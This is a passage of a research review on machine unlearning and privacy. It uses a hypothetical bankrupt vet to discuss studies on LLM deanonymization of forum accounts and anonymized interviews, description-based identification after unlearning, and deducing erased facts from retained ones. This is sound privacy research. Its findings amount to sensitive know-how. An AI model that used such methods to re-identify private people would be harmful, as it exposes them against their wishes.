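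Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed to address this problem with ℓ-diversity, which requires the records in each group to have a variety of values for the secret. In Varga's case, some of the 44 vets would have to be solvent. But a reader who knows enough to rule out the solvent ones can still conclude that Varga is insolvent.

### Identifying someone a model has never read about

Most of the methods described so far compare entries in a table. A language model can find the same kinds of clues in ordinary writing, even if it learned nothing about the person during training. It needs only a text about them and another source that includes their name, such as a collection of profiles or a web search.

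*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* describes experiments from early 2026 that measured how well language models can identify the people behind online accounts. Nobody can check the answers for truly anonymous accounts, so Lermen's team used people who had publicly linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profile. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and tested whether the models could match the two again. There were 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 forum users to choose from.

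The system summarized what each person had revealed, narrowed down the candidates by similarity and compared the most promising ones. It could also decline to guess. Precision is the share of its guesses that were right, and recall is the share of people it correctly identified. Guessing only when confident usually raises a system's precision but lowers its recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
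|---|---|---|
| Matching method from the Netflix study, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of summaries alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then comparison by models with extended reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method used a fixed list of attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. It ranked the right person first in about 5% of cases, but gave no reliable way to pick out its correct guesses. The comparison was unfair because the method was designed for ratings, so the team ran another test with films. They split each person's Reddit posts into two simulated accounts, one for the main film forum and one for smaller film forums, and gave both methods the same films, ratings and dates. The language models did better again, but their recall at 90% precision was only 8.5%. Recall rose from 3.1% for people whose two accounts had one film in common to 48.1% for those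 with ten or more.

Adding candidates made people only somewhat harder to identify. In the forum experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 45% with a million. By this estimate, increasing the pool from 1,000 to a million would protect only about a third of the people the system could otherwise identify.

However, in each of these tests, the right person was always in the pool of candidates. In real life they may not be, and then any guess is wrong. Suppose that a system correctly identifies 50% of the people who are in the pool, picks the wrong person for another 2%, and makes a guess for 1% of the people who are not in the pool. Its precision is 96% if everyone is in the pool, but only 33% if one person in 100 is. Lermen's team allowed for this in a further experiment with Reddit users. They estimated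 that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could identify about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision, by guessing only when it was very confident.

The people in the main experiment may also have been unusually easy to identify. They had linked their forum accounts to professional profiles, so they were not trying to hide and probably revealed more than someone who wanted to stay anonymous would.

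### Whether the models were only remembering

This evidence would be less relevant to unlearning if the models had simply memorized who owned each account. The researchers think the training data probably included Hacker News and Reddit, but not LinkedIn profiles. They also found that more reasoning improved the results, raising recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45% in the forum experiment. They take this improvement as evidence that memorization can't fully explain the results.

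That argument is weaker than it looks, because reasoning also helps models recall what they have memorized, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions. A better argument is that the models were given both texts. If a forum user mentions a school, a city and two former employers, and a LinkedIn profile lists the same ones, a model can match the two accounts without having seen either before. Some of the correct matches may still have involved memory, and finding out how many would require testing a model trained without these accounts.

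### Anonymized interviews and web search

Removing names from a text offers limited protection against a model that can search the web. Lermen reports that an AI agent identified 9 of 125 scientists from anonymized interviews about their use of AI, although the team had to judge by hand whether the matches were right.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested how much more editing it takes to prevent re-identification. They began with 1,250 interviews from the same collection and kept the 53 in which an agent had already identified the speaker, or a small group such as a paper's coauthors, with evidence the researchers could check. They then anonymized these interviews in several ways and gave the results to agents based on three models. To measure how much useful information survived, they paired facts about the speaker with points the speaker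 made and calculated the share of pairs that remained.

| How the interviews were anonymized | Speakers identified, out of 53 (range across three models) | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
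| Repeated rewriting to hide eight standard attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA does better than the repeated rewriting partly because it first looks for details in each interview that could identify that particular speaker, rather than relying on a standard list of attributes such as age, location and occupation. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the eight standard attributes, the agents identified 3 to 14 speakers instead of 0 to 7. A list drawn up in advance will miss some of what makes a person recognizable, which is also a weakness of k-anonymity.

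The 53 interviews are a small, deliberately difficult sample, about 4% of the collection, so most speakers in the collection were not this easy to find. But AURA offers no guarantee. The most successful agent against it identified 6 or 7 speakers, while another identified between 0 and 3, and a future model may find more.

A model may not need facts about someone's life to identify them. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used language models to find texts, including anonymous reviews, by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates, with accuracy well above chance. A year earlier, Rocher and colleagues had predicted that an existing method for recognizing authors would lose accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Both results can be right, because a scaling law predicts how one method will perform with more candidates, not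 how much better the next method will be.

### What unlearning cannot prevent

A model trained from scratch without any documents about Varga could still identify her. A user could give it the old newspaper report on the bankruptcy of "the vet by the station", which mentions that she was 38 in 2009, and a professional register that lists vets by town and birth year. The model could infer that the vet was born in 1970 or 1971, find the one woman in the register who fits, and name Ilse Varga.

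This model is the retrained reference, so even a perfect unlearning method would leave a model that can identify her from these two documents. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model worse at reading and comparing documents, which would also make it worse at most of what people use it for. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests or could monitor its use for misuse, but Lermen points out that each step of identifying someone can look like an ordinary task, and that neither measure works for models whose weights are public. Lermen considers it more effective, at least in the short term, for websites to restrict bulk access to their users' data.

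Unlearning can change how much information a user has to supply. If the model has memorized the bankruptcy, a description of Varga may be enough to make the model reveal it. After successful unlearning, the user has to find the newspaper report or the court notice first. Unlearning makes little practical difference to Varga as long as both are easy to find online and the model can search for them. It matters much more once the newspaper has taken down its report and the court has deleted its notice, because the model may then hold the last accessible record of her bankruptcy.

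## Recovering the person from a description without the name

A few ordinary attributes can single out Ilse Varga in a register of vets and replace her name in a question to a model. A user who doesn't know her name, or who gets no answer about "Ilse Varga", can ask about the vet in that town who was born in 1971. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each way of reaching the same information an access path. A name is one path to the bankruptcy, and a description, a photo or a translated question may be others.

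Lizzo and Heck made Llama 3 unlearn TOFU's invented authors in one language, then tested whether it had forgotten them in another. After unlearning in English, the model passed the test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. They also found that different languages share some of the weights behind a fact. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

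Names and descriptions could work in a similar way. If the model uses the same part to identify Varga from either one, a developer could block both by removing that part. Otherwise, the model would still be able to identify Varga from a description after unlearning the name.

### Two facts about an unnamed person

Each question in ShadowBench, which Maharjan and Liu built from Wikipedia articles, gives one fact about an unnamed person, and the model has to pick which of four other facts is about the same person. One question describes someone who founded the Boring Company to construct tunnels. The right answer is that this person provided the initial idea and money for the solar company SolarCity. A model that recognizes Elon Musk from the first fact can look for the option that describes him.

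The questions cover 84 famous and 397 lesser-known people in technology, tennis and acting. In the first version, a model could use several shortcuts, such as matching "she" in the question with an option about a woman, or ruling out a pioneer of the 1950s because the question was clearly about the 2020s. The final version replaces names and pronouns with "the subject", and its wrong options describe people of the same gender, similar fame and roughly the same generation.

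To measure how much the name helps, Maharjan and Liu put it back into the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where random guessing would score 25%:

| People | GPT-5.4, with name | GPT-5.4, without | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with name | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 97.6 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| Technology, lesser-known | 89.1 | 76.6 | 91.6 | 80.7 |
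| Tennis, famous | 93.4 | 87.3 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Tennis, lesser-known | 85.1 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 79.1 |
| Acting, famous | 96.8 | 95.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Acting, lesser-known | 77.6 | 56.9 | 78.4 | 61.7 |

For famous people, removing the name lowered these models' scores by at most about six percentage points, so a description worked almost as well as a name. For lesser-known people, scores fell by between 6 and 21 points.

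Maharjan and Liu conclude that models depend heavily on names to retrieve facts. Part of the drop has a simpler explanation, though. Without the name, a model has to work out who the person is before it can answer, and this extra step can fail. And for someone who wants to be forgotten, the accuracy that remains matters more than the drop. Even for lesser-known actors, both models chose the right fact more than half the time. (These actors do have Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences, whereas Varga has none.)

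### Elon Musk after unlearning

The unlearning test used a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B. The forget set contained 300 question-answer pairs about Musk, all written to include his name. Maharjan and Liu then tested the model on questions that left out his name, using only those it had answered correctly before unlearning while naming Musk in its reasoning. Both scores therefore start at 100%.

| Measure | Original model | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with KL penalty | NPO with KL penalty |
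|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with correct answers to direct questions (0 to 1) | 0.311 | 0.272 | 0.282 | 0.112 |
| Nameless questions about Musk answered correctly | 100% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Musk's name in the reasoning | 100% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| Nameless questions about people to keep answered correctly | 100% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

The most solid result is that the model still wrote Musk's name about nine times out of ten. It couldn't have picked the name from a list, because the questions and options replace it with "the subject". Unlearning therefore left the model's ability to name him from a description almost intact.

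NPO did more damage to the next step, from the name to the right option. The unlearned model named Musk in 92% of cases but answered only 65% correctly, so in at least 27% of cases it named him and still chose the wrong fact. Results for other famous people varied. For acting, the model wrote the name in 77% of cases but chose the right option in only 37%, while for tennis it wrote the name in 74% and chose the right option in 79%.

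The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. NPO lowered the model's accuracy by 35 points on questions about Musk, but also by 24 points on questions about people it was supposed to remember, so only about 11 points of the loss are specific to Musk. The percentages are consistent with a test of 77 questions, which would give the 65% a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 65%.

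Two of the three methods had also barely reduced direct recall, judging by the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers. If a model can still answer questions that use the name, its success with a description doesn't show that descriptions get around unlearning. But all three methods greatly reduced the average probability of each token in the correct answers, from 40% to 0.8% after gradient ascent, 1.4% with the KL penalty and 0.04% after NPO. The models had become much less likely to produce the exact wording of those answers, even though two of them still gave replies that overlapped with it about as much as before.

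NPO reduced the overlap much further, but it did so for everyone, including the people the model was supposed to remember, for whom the overlap fell from 0.27 to 0.10. In the mildest NPO run, the overlap for Musk had already dropped to 0.10 while the average token probability was still 36%. The model may have started to phrase its replies differently.

None of these models had clearly forgotten Musk by name while remembering everyone else. With longer training, the model still named Musk in nearly every case until its general ability broke down. In Llama-3-8B, unlearning reduced the naming rate to between 0% and 36%, but accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember also fell, to between 37% and 52%.

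### Through the name and around it

Given a description of Varga without her name, a model can retrieve her bankruptcy either by first identifying her name or by linking her other attributes directly to the bankruptcy.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 63% when it was told not to name the person, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the name. The researchers had selected questions that the model had already answered correctly, so it might have missed a few on a second attempt even without the instruction, but a 37-point drop is large.

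The evidence that a model can identify a person's other attributes without using the name comes from obscure people. After NPO, Qwen3-8B never wrote their names, but it still answered 90% of the selected questions correctly for technology, 60% for tennis and 62.5% for acting. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to direct links between the attributes and consider it a more serious privacy risk than a model naming celebrities.

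Another result suggests a different explanation, although their inference may still be right. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% on lesser-known people in technology whether or not the question included the name. For tennis players the name added about three points, and for actors it made almost no difference. If the name doesn't help, the model probably isn't recalling much about the person. It may be matching topics, for example by pairing a fact about chip design with another about chips. A model could do this without having read about the person, so there is no reason to expect unlearning to prevent it.

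The samples also seem tiny. Lesser-known people have only about 8 to 11 questions each on average, and the three percentages match 9 out of 10, 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 8. Maharjan and Liu also don't report how often the model named these people before unlearning, so the 0% afterwards could mean either that unlearning worked well on the first step or that the model never named them to begin with.

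Even a correct answer that doesn't mention the name can come about in several ways:

| How the model gets from the description to the bankruptcy | Does this require memory of Varga? |
|---|---|
| It writes her name and recalls the bankruptcy from it | Yes |
| It identifies her in its internal vectors without writing her name | Yes |
| It associates her other attributes directly with the bankruptcy | Yes |
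| It guesses from the question or from what it knows about similar people | No |

The results for obscure people rule out only the first row. The second row is a real possibility, since Biran and colleagues found that they could often tell from a model's vectors whom a description referred to before the model had written anything. The difference matters to a developer because changing how the model represents Varga might stop it from identifying her internally, but wouldn't necessarily break a direct link between her attributes and the bankruptcy.

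### Sixty invented people

Using invented people lets researchers know exactly what a model has learned about each person. Sun and colleagues used 60 of them in IDUnlearn-Bench, a test for models that take both images and text. Each person has 25 attributes and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and personal documents. The researchers fine-tuned six models on these profiles, then used nine configurations of seven unlearning methods to make the models forget one or five people.

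The benchmark has four kinds of test:

| Test | What the model has to do | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | Give an attribute of a person identified by name, face or fingerprint | 42 |
| Identity access | Name the person from an attribute, document or image | 22 |
| Identity binding | Say whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person | 8 |
| Identity reconstruction | Combine clues, such as a relationship and an attribute | 9 |

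Many methods failed even when the test did not involve descriptions. With five people to forget, NPO left Qwen3-VL-8B able to answer 97% of the attribute questions about them. R2MU, a method designed for models that reason in writing, reduced the score to 9% for the people to forget, but also to 8% for everyone else.

MMUnlearner was more selective. It chooses which weights to change by estimating which ones matter for the people to forget and which matter for the people to keep. Its language-only version cut attribute access on the 4B model from 99% to 45% for the people to forget, but only from 100% to 94% for the rest.

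Sun and colleagues argue that a person can often still be reconstructed after direct access has weakened. On the 8B model, for instance, the language-only version left attribute access at 14% but reconstruction at 33%. However, untrained models already scored between 24% and 29% on reconstruction, although they had never seen the invented people. A fairer comparison subtracts the untrained score:

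share of learning that survived = (score after unlearning − untrained score) / (score before unlearning − untrained score)

For reconstruction on the 2B model, this is (46.7 − 27.8) / (77.8 − 27.8), or 38%. These are the shares after language-only MMUnlearner:

| Test | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 30% | 39% | 7% |
| Identity access | 33% | 57% | 11% |
| Identity reconstruction | 38% | 110% | 11% |

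After unlearning, reconstruction improved slightly on the 4B model. On the other two models, it fell only a little less than attribute access did. The 8B model's figures were low, but its attribute access for the people it was meant to retain also fell, from 100% to 64%.

An untrained model is only a rough reference, because a model trained on the other 55 people would have learned which answers are common and might guess better. Sun and colleagues trained such a model for use in NPO but don't report its scores.

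### From an attribute back to the person

The reverse-lookup results are stronger evidence. Before unlearning, the three Qwen3-VL models knew some person-attribute pairs in both directions. After language-only MMUnlearner, they could give the person's attribute for only 4% to 40% of those pairs, but could still name the person from the attribute for 60% to 100%.

Random guessing can't explain the model's success at naming people, because a random choice among 60 names would be right less than 2% of the time. The imbalance probably arose because no training question gave an attribute and asked for the person. Unlearning made attributes less probable after a name, face or fingerprint, but did not directly train the model to stop giving a name after an attribute.

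LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite imbalance. The same method removed all the reverse lookups and left 20% of the pairs accessible only in the forward direction.

Hiding the name in a document did little to prevent identification after unlearning. Sun and colleagues asked models to identify people from personal records, sometimes with the explicit identifiers masked. Across 15 combinations of model and MMUnlearner version, 54% of originally correct identifications survived unlearning with the identifiers present and 52% with them masked. In many cases, the remaining details and the layout of the document were evidently enough to identify the person.

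Trying several ways of identifying the person also recovers more than trying one. After language-only MMUnlearner, the 2B model still gave 25% of the attributes it had previously known when asked with a name, 55% with a face and 41% with a fingerprint. At least one of the three recovered 71% of the attributes. A developer who tests each one separately would underestimate what a persistent user can find.

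### Correct answers that need no memory

Sun and colleagues also found that attributes shared by many people survived more often than unique ones. The percentages below count an attribute as recovered if the model gave it in response to any of the three identifiers. They are averages over the same 15 combinations, each with five people to forget:

| Attribute | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100% |
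| Medication | 98.67% |
| Nationality | 82.67% |
| Date of birth | 41.33% |
| Address | 32% |
| ID number | 30.67% |

The top figures are the least convincing evidence of memory. A model that guessed at random between two genders would be right at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. The scoring may also have been too generous, since it accepts any reply that contains the correct answer, even inside another word. If the profiles use "male" and "female", the reply "female" would count as correct for a man. Medication is also easy to guess, since a model that always answered "None" would be right for 41 of the 60 people (68%).

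The ID numbers, at the bottom of the table, are much better evidence, because a model could hardly guess someone's ID number. The 30.67% corresponds to 23 of 75 cases, and in those the model must still have held something about the person.

For Varga, it would matter little if, after unlearning, a model guessed that she was a veterinarian because it had learned about thousands of other vets, but it would matter much more if it gave the exact date of her bankruptcy.

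The identity-binding test has a different weakness because the correct answer is always "yes". On the 2B model, the three versions of MMUnlearner raised the score for the people to forget from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning can make it easier to link records of the same person. But the score for the people to keep also rose, from 34% to between 54% and 74%, so the model had probably become more likely to answer "yes" in general. Before any training on the profiles, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 of these questions.

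That explanation fits the 8B model less well. Language-only MMUnlearner raised the score for the people to forget from 65% to 77.5%, but lowered it for the others from 52% to 30%. The rise is only five more correct answers out of 40, however, and the other two versions lowered the score. A better test would include pairs of images from different people, where the right answer is "no".

### A photo with a vague description

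Some unlearning methods still work when a question includes a description. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities and retain those of seven others. They then asked the model to name the person in a photo, with or without a hint too vague to identify anyone by itself. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, the hint described a veteran coach of competitive teams.

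These are the percentages of photos for which the model gave the right name after several of the methods:

| Method | Forgotten, photo only | Forgotten, with description | Kept, photo only | Kept, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 95.0 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 | 57.9 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 65.6 |
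| MMUnlearner | 0 | 0 | 86.9 | 96.7 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

After unlearning with RMU, SLUG or RAZOR, the model named the forgotten celebrities more often when given the description. But the description helped at least as much with the people the model was supposed to remember. RMU seems to have made the model worse at naming faces in general, and the description partly offset that.

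The results for MMUnlearner and HFRU are more encouraging. Both kept the three celebrities' names from returning, and the model could still name the others in most photos. But either method might still fail against a written description alone. HFRU changes only the vision encoder, which processes images. A question without a photo wouldn't use the encoder, so the language model would still have whatever it knew about Ferguson.

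The result for MMUnlearner doesn't necessarily contradict what Sun and colleagues found, because the tests were different. Lin and colleagues asked for the name of a person in a photo, whereas Sun and colleagues also asked for attributes, document owners and relationships. A method can stop a model from naming a person in a photo but leave it able to answer the other kinds of question.

### Erased characters in image generators

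Developers of image generators have a similar problem when they try to erase a character or an artist's style. They usually specify what to erase with a keyword such as "Mario". In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a prompt that didn't name Mario but asked for a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache and blue overalls, in the style of a Nintendo cartoon. The prompt could still lead a model to draw Mario after an erasure method had targeted his name.

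How easily an erased concept returns depends on the concept. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested 11 erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. A language model wrote prompts that did not name the erased concept but had produced it before erasure. After one method erased Van Gogh's style, a request for a painting of a starry night brought it back.

The methods averaged at least 0.93 out of 1 for artistic styles when the prompt named the artist, but only 0.18 to 0.58 when it didn't. They did better with celebrities, averaging 0.48 to 0.75 on prompts without the name. (The score also measures how closely the new image resembles the original, so it isn't simply a success rate.) Celebrities may be harder to recover because a short description rarely specifies a face precisely, whereas a few facts can identify someone to a language model. Even so, some methods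 failed when prompts referred indirectly to Donald Trump.

Pham and colleagues improved the erasure by training on prompts that put the keyword in different contexts, rather than on the keyword alone. They paired each prompt with one that replaced the target but kept the context. For a celebrity, the pair might be "Henry Cavill waving" and "a man waving", which teaches the model to change the person but keep the waving. With one of the erasure methods, this training made images from the nameless prompt resemble Mario less, although some resemblance remained.

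A developer could try something similar with Varga by adding descriptions to the forget set and pairing them with descriptions of other vets. This might work, because Mahmood and colleagues reduced recovery from nameless questions by suppressing a person's direction in the model. But for a famous person like Musk, the evidence so far suggests that unlearning the name doesn't make a model forget the person, because the model could still identify him from a description. The invented people show that the same can happen with someone who isn't famous, at least when a model has learned about them through fine-tuning. For someone as obscure as Varga, whose details a model picked up from a few web pages, nobody has yet shown whether a correct answer to a description comes from memory or a good guess.

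## Deducing erased facts from facts the model keeps

A model that has completely lost the date of Ilse Varga's bankruptcy may still be able to deduce it from other facts it learned and kept. If it retains the facts that she co-owned a clinic and that the clinic bankrupted its owners in 2009, it can combine them to get the date, and so can anyone who asks it about both. This deduction is different from remembering the erased fact or guessing based on other vets.

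Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call unlearning superficial if it removes a fact but leaves others that imply it. Deep unlearning removes the fact together with enough supporting facts that nobody can deduce it from the rest. In their example, the fact to erase is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that no longer states this may still hold that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. (Wyatt could be a stepson, but their rules ignore this.)

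Removing one of those two facts may not be enough either. If the model forgets who Wyatt's father is but remembers that Xavier's child is Wyatt, the father comes straight back. The definition therefore has to cover chains of deductions:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

k is the fact to erase, K is every fact the model contained before unlearning, U is the set of facts the method removed, and R is a list of deduction rules. Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts when the rules are applied until they produce nothing new. Deep unlearning succeeds if k is not in Ω.

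Ideally, U would also be minimal, meaning that restoring any one of its facts would make k deducible again. There are usually several minimal sets. Wu and colleagues measure recall, the share of a minimal set that a method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. Recall below 100% leaves k deducible because every fact in a minimal set has to be removed.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. They then tried to erase 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Removing only the target fact did little damage, but making it impossible to deduce sometimes required removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods could both remove 80% of the facts needed to erase a target and keep 80% of the rest. The best result came from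 gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts once it had removed 80% of the necessary ones.

### Facts that suggest an answer without proving it

Family trees follow fairly strict rules, but much of the evidence that identifies people is weaker. A model that has unlearned who runs a company may still retain who attends its board meetings and signs its decisions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this kind of evidence. The test represents a model's knowledge as a graph, in which people, places and things are points and each fact is a line between two points, weighted by the model's confidence in it.

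They took 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database that draws on Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then scored each fact as follows:

1. Ask the model about facts connected to the subject of the erased fact. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown".
2. Keep the facts it confirms with enough confidence, and continue from them, up to three steps from the subject.
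3. Give these facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and ask it to rate from 0 to 5 how surely the erased fact follows from them alone.
4. Calculate how far the rating has fallen since before unlearning, as a share of the original rating.

A score of 1 means that the fact no longer follows at all, and 0 means that nothing has changed. For comparison, the researchers also scored each fact directly, ignoring related facts. These are some of the results for models that they trained on questions about the facts to erase:

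| Model and method | Direct score | Score with related facts | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO, adapter only | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama, gradient ascent, all weights | 0.80 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent, adapter only | 0.47 | 0.29 | 93% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent, all weights | 0.89 | 0.82 | 73% |

Counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because the method had hardly worked. One drop of 74%, for example, was from 0.027 to 0.007. But the score also fell in settings where direct forgetting was fairly successful.

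One of the erased facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact, but it retained the facts that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the erased fact from these two, which make it a good guess but don't prove it.

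Facts in which the model was less confident also helped the judge deduce the erased ones. When Wei and colleagues counted only high-confidence facts, unlearning looked more successful than it was. This matters for someone like Varga, because a model probably has low confidence in most of what it learned about her.

### Finding the supporting facts and cutting them

These tests show that supporting facts survive, but a developer also needs to know which ones to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a method called DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts). It has four steps:

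1. Search. Ask the model for facts about the subject of the target fact, and list the people and things in its reply. Add others that the reply leaves out but that a tool called the Jacobian lens can read from the model's inner layers. Ask the model how each is connected to the subject, then continue from there until a path reaches the other end of the target fact or becomes too long.
2. Prune. Have a language model check whether the facts on each path really support the target, and discard the paths that don't. Then discard any path containing a fact that the original model can't confidently pick out in a multiple-choice question.
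3. Cut. Give each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. Choose the cheapest set of facts that includes at least one from every path.
4. Unlearn. Add these facts to the forget set along with the target, and apply any ordinary unlearning method.

Reading the inner layers during the search raised the share of targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93% in Gemma4-31B and from 91% to 96% in Qwen3.5-27B. The search took an average of 158 seconds per target on Gemma and 80 seconds on Qwen.

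The researchers tested DUMIC on relationships from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact the search found, and the targets with only the facts in the minimum cut. They unlearned each set using NPO with training on a retain set. The score in the table is the average weakening of the supporting paths, where 1 means that every path is broken.

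| Model and forget set | Facts to forget | Score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen, cheapest cut | 236 | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 639 | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma, cheapest cut | 232 | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

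Before unlearning, the models scored 90% and 81% on the reasoning test. On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting that removing every supporting fact did, with much less damage. On Gemma, it worked clearly better than removing only the targets, but much of the support survived. A high forgetting score can also mean the model is broken. Gradient ascent on all the supporting facts in Gemma produced a perfect score of 1, but it left no nearby facts unchanged and the reasoning score was zero.

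Part of the benefit came from training on more examples. When the researchers trained Qwen on 236 examples for the targets alone, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.72, about half the gain from the cut. Extra examples also accounted for about half the gain with plain gradient ascent. The rest must have come from choosing the right facts.

Removing only the targets can even make the model more confident of the facts that support them. This happened in one run that trained only a small adapter and kept Qwen's weights fixed, as shown by the negative score of −0.64. With the minimum cut, the score was 0.55.

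The score measures how well a model retains the supporting facts, not whether it can combine them. A path counts as broken if the model incorrectly answers a question about any one of its facts. Rewording the question, or the kind of relearning that restores other suppressed facts, might repair the path.

### The cheapest cut for Ilse Varga

Suppose a developer uses DUMIC to erase the fact that Ilse Varga went bankrupt in 2009, and the search finds two paths. The numbers are the model's confidence in each fact:

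- Varga co-owned a clinic (0.9), and the clinic went bankrupt in 2009 (0.6).
- Varga is married to Jonas (0.5), and Jonas and his wife went bankrupt in 2009 (0.8).

Suppose also that the clinic's owners were personally liable for its debts, so that its bankruptcy is good evidence of hers. The developer has to remove at least one fact from each path, which gives four options:

| Facts removed | Cost | Does it protect her from someone who knows about her clinic and her marriage? |
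|---|---|---|
| The clinic's bankruptcy and the marriage | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | No |
| The co-ownership and the marriage | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | No |
| The clinic's bankruptcy and the couple's bankruptcy | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | Yes |
| The co-ownership and the couple's bankruptcy | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | No |

DUMIC would select the first option, which deletes a fact about the clinic. Former employees, unpaid suppliers and the other owner may have reasons to ask about the clinic's bankruptcy, and none of them requested its removal.

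The second option is to remove only facts that name Varga, which would keep the clinic's record at a cost of 1.4. This would still remove a fact about Jonas, since the marriage is his too. It would also leave in place the statement that "Jonas and his wife" went bankrupt, which is about Varga although it doesn't name her.

The costs are debatable because they are based on the model's confidence in each fact, which doesn't measure how much the fact matters to anyone. If the developer valued the clinic's record more and set its cost above 0.9, the second option would have the lowest cost. Without such an adjustment, DUMIC tends to erase the facts in which the model has the least confidence. For a person like Varga, those will often be facts about another obscure person or a small business.

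The last column shows that breaking a path by removing any one of its facts, as DUMIC does, may not be enough. It works if the user has to get every fact from the model, but Varga's neighbours already know whom she married and where she worked. If the model forgets the marriage, they can supply that fact themselves and ask about Jonas. Sun and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark of invented people, where a questioner may use a forgotten person's ties to people the model should remember. Only the third option protects Varga from her neighbours, and it removes two facts about other people's finances.

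Deep unlearning can therefore require removing more than retraining would. A model retrained without any document that names Varga could still learn about the clinic's bankruptcy from an article that doesn't mention her. The retrained reference would then allow the model to keep that fact, but deep unlearning may require removing it, regardless of how far the law says one person's erasure should extend.

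### Questions that use the erased fact as a step

Deep unlearning traces an erased fact back to the facts it can be deduced from. Other tests use indirect questions that can be answered only with the erased fact. If the erased fact is the year Ilse Varga went bankrupt, one such question is "Who was prime minister when Ilse Varga went bankrupt?"

In *Breaking Chains*, an early test of this kind, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to unlearn single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on those facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive comes from. After NPO with training on a retain set, they could still extract the right answer to 90.0% of these indirect questions, compared with 98.1% before. But they could also still extract 66.8% of the unlearned facts directly, so the use of indirect questions only partly explains the failure.

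The proposed remedy splits a question into steps and refuses to answer if the unlearned model seems unsure about any of them. This suppresses the facts without erasing them, since the original model provides the provisional answer to each step and the developer has to keep a copy of it with nothing removed.

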